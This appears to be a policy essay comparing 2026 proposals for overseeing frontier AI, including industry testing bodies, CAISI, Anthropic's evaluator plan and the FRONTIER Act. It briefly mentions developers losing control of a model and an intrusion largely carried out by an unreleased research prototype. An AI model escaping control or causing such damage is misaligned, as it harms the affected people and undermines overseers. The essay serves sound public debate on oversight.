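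Hassabis would have the industry body itself test models for up to 30 days before release. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Past cases strongly support secrecy. Unannounced back-checks exposed false readings in Gujarat, and KPMG improved its paperwork once it knew which audits the inspectors had chosen.

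Fortune (2026) called the proposal politically astute, because the review would start as voluntary and the administration had repeatedly rejected licensing. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Passing the body's tests would become a condition of release in the United States once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan, because Hassabis sets no date for making the tests mandatory and does not say who would decide when they are good enough. The grid's rules were also voluntary at first, and became mandatory only after the 2003 blackout.

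Thomas would make SRO membership compulsory by statute. The supervisor could order the SRO to write a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the result was inadequate. FERC's lack of this power delayed the winter standards, and Thomas's design addresses that problem more directly than any other proposal.

Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If they took in $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million, about 20 times CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026.

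Thomas's board is less convincing. Although independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, each new independent one would need majority support from both groups. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. Thomas's expectation that developers will want their rivals investigated has the least historical support, since Nasdaq's dealers did not want this when they all profited from the same violation.

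The Treasury plan would have made the SEC the supervisor. The SEC's long experience of reviewing an industry body's rules is the best argument for choosing it, but it has much less to offer on testing. Thomas objects that it lacks the technical expertise and secure facilities to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, and in the Madoff case its staff failed to check false claims even in a field they were supposed to know.

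The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would give the testing to institutions with a record of public-interest work. Their example pairs RAND, a research organization experienced in classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights nonprofit. Industry could pay for shared test equipment but not for the work of defining "safe". The failure of credit ratings before 2008 supports keeping the evaluators independent of the companies they judge. Enforcement is the least supported part of the proposal, because the specialists don't settle who would act on a bad result. Companies follow even well-made accounting standards because governments require them to.

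### A government agency at the center

OpenAI argues that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". Under its proposal, Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine developers' security, their internal use of models, and their progress toward AI that speeds up AI research.

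Compulsory testing is the best-supported part of this plan. CAISI now depends on agreements that developers can decline to renew, whereas the accounting oversight board, which can demand records, found many faults that peer reviewers had overlooked.

But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up when an honest report could get them closed, but a bad report from CAISI could not stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A president who disliked the tests could make them irrelevant by keeping CAISI short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet and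 policymakers would have to build much of it.

OpenAI's proposal would also require developers to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". That duty might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because an unreleased research prototype did most of the damage.

Anthropic proposes requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and the full version of its latest risk report, and could publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. To stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators, pay them from a common fund, and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases. Of the three companies' plans, Anthropic's is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, though it presents the fund and random assignment as options.

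Anthropic's rule on incidents has much less support. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's rule probably would not have either.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labor groups had opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

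The bill puts a new under secretary of commerce in charge and gives larger developers more duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents. If it also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed the framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and also cover models the company used only internally.

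Incident reporting is the bill's strongest part. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified. FERC similarly ordered NERC to extend its reporting rules to attempted intrusions.

The record supports the verification system least, because each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill includes some protection, since the under secretary could order another assessment to check the first, and would have to revoke the license of any verifier that had passed inadequately protected models without reporting the problem. But the bill doesn't require a regular share of assessments to be repeated, and it would protect verifiers from lawsuits over disasters except in cases of willful misconduct.

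Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation would therefore cost a developer at most $30 million, while in the earlier example it could gain $411 million by skipping 30 days of tests. A judge could also order the developer to comply, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

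### Who could stop a release

The proposals differ most on the power to block a model. OpenAI would leave every release decision to the developer. Hassabis's plan would bar models that fail their tests from the US market, but only in its compulsory stage.

Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Anthropic's framework is more cautious, offering a range of options and saying policymakers could start with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court to act. Under another, it could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, not on its own assessment of the danger.

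These limits would protect developers from an official with a grudge, a reasonable concern after the export controls of June 2026. They would also make the agency depend on the evaluators. If an evaluator wrongly found no significant risk, the agency could stop the model only after showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court first. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's law. A final order would have to include written reasons, and every order would have to state what would end it, which is much more explanation than Anthropic got in June. But if a developer's tests were poor and there was no imminent catastrophic risk,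 the developer would face only modest fines and a lawsuit, and it could keep selling the model during the case.

OpenAI has a good argument for waiting, since a new and overloaded office with a veto could delay useful models for months. This supports building up CAISI before giving it a veto, but it is a weak reason never to give anyone that power.

### The risk level that nobody sets

None of the proposals specifies how much danger the public should accept. The FRONTIER Act comes closest by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But when estimates of the danger vary as widely as in the earlier biological weapons example, one licensed verifier could approve a model and another reject it, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the law. The Commerce Department would approve each verifier's methods in advance, but a company paid by the developer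 would make the first judgment about how much danger the public must bear.

OpenAI would let developers explain why the remaining risk is "appropriately managed", and Anthropic relies on a finding of "significant" risk. Google wants FARO to enforce "objective scientific measures" of safety, but those measures cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. None of the plans sets a numerical goal like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for reactor accidents.

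### What would happen to state laws

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a full federal system is in place. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework, and it would preserve people's right to sue under state law. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that add new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it would leave consumer protection to the states. State attorneys general could enforce much of the federal law, unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation.

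A single set of national rules would be easier for developers to follow, but states are the main protection against a president who tells a federal supervisor to do nothing. Under such rules, California could probably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI, which relies on general business and nuisance law. But it might no longer be able to pass a wider incident law to close the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed.

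### Small and open-weight developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need for a complicated certification process. Axios reports that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and that critics fear the rules could entrench the largest companies. One reason is that an audit costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. A basic audit at $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated, would take 0.06 percent of a $1 billion budget but 3 percent of a $20 million one.

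The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it would leave small companies alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas argues that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of frontier computing.

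These answers suit most startups, but they make it harder to cover a small developer that builds a dangerous model. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computing power over time, and would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure. Hassabis's threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but the developer would then face the same review as Google. Government could reduce that burden by paying for small developers' tests, as Thomas proposes for open-weight models.

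Spending thresholds do little to help open-weight developers, because their difficulty comes from what the rules require. A strict verifier might refuse to approve any powerful open model because its developer could not monitor or withdraw it after release. A refusal would also remove a competitor of the leading companies, so a public agency should make that decision.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the administration's draft order. Both have commercial interests. Meta competes with SAFA's founders, and Nvidia sells chips to developers of all sizes and could lose sales if rules slowed training. The three companies asking for regulation have commercial interests too, and Zuckerberg and Huang have reason to distrust rules that those companies would help write. Their objection is strongest against SAFA, whose founders would choose the threshold themselves,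 and weaker against rules that Congress and a public agency would set for everyone.

### Critics from two directions

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, would allow industry bodies only a narrow role under strong public regulation. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, asks in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* how to make AI companies decide in the public interest. He had argued in a 2024 article for Brookings that safety standards must be enforceable and apply to every company, because otherwise some companies would cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want Congress to act, with civil society and the people affected by AI represented.

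Events since 2024 have supported Wheeler's warning. Several developers have weakened their safety pledges, and Anthropic blamed competition for its decision to do so. Critics who want public rules to lead still have to explain how the agency would get expert staff and stay independent of the president, both of which CAISI has struggled to do.

The Cato Institute worries that a FINRA for AI would turn into an ordinary federal regulator under a private name. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely in charge of themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and penalties. Cato expects federal control over an AI body to grow in the same way. If the body can keep a company out of the market, the Constitution requires public review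 of its decisions, and that review brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Cato accepts that some of the added control over the exchanges was justified. Later history suggests that control may not have been enough, because long after 1975 the NASD failed to investigate its dealers' pricing convention despite SEC oversight.

The least supported part of Cato's plan is competition among specialized private evaluators, since colleges could choose a lenient accreditor, ACICS. Its treatment of enforcement is much better supported. Federal agencies would compel disclosure, punish developers and suspend models, or at least review such decisions before they took effect. On enforcement, Cato, a libertarian think tank, is closer to Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors than to the reported plan for SAFA.
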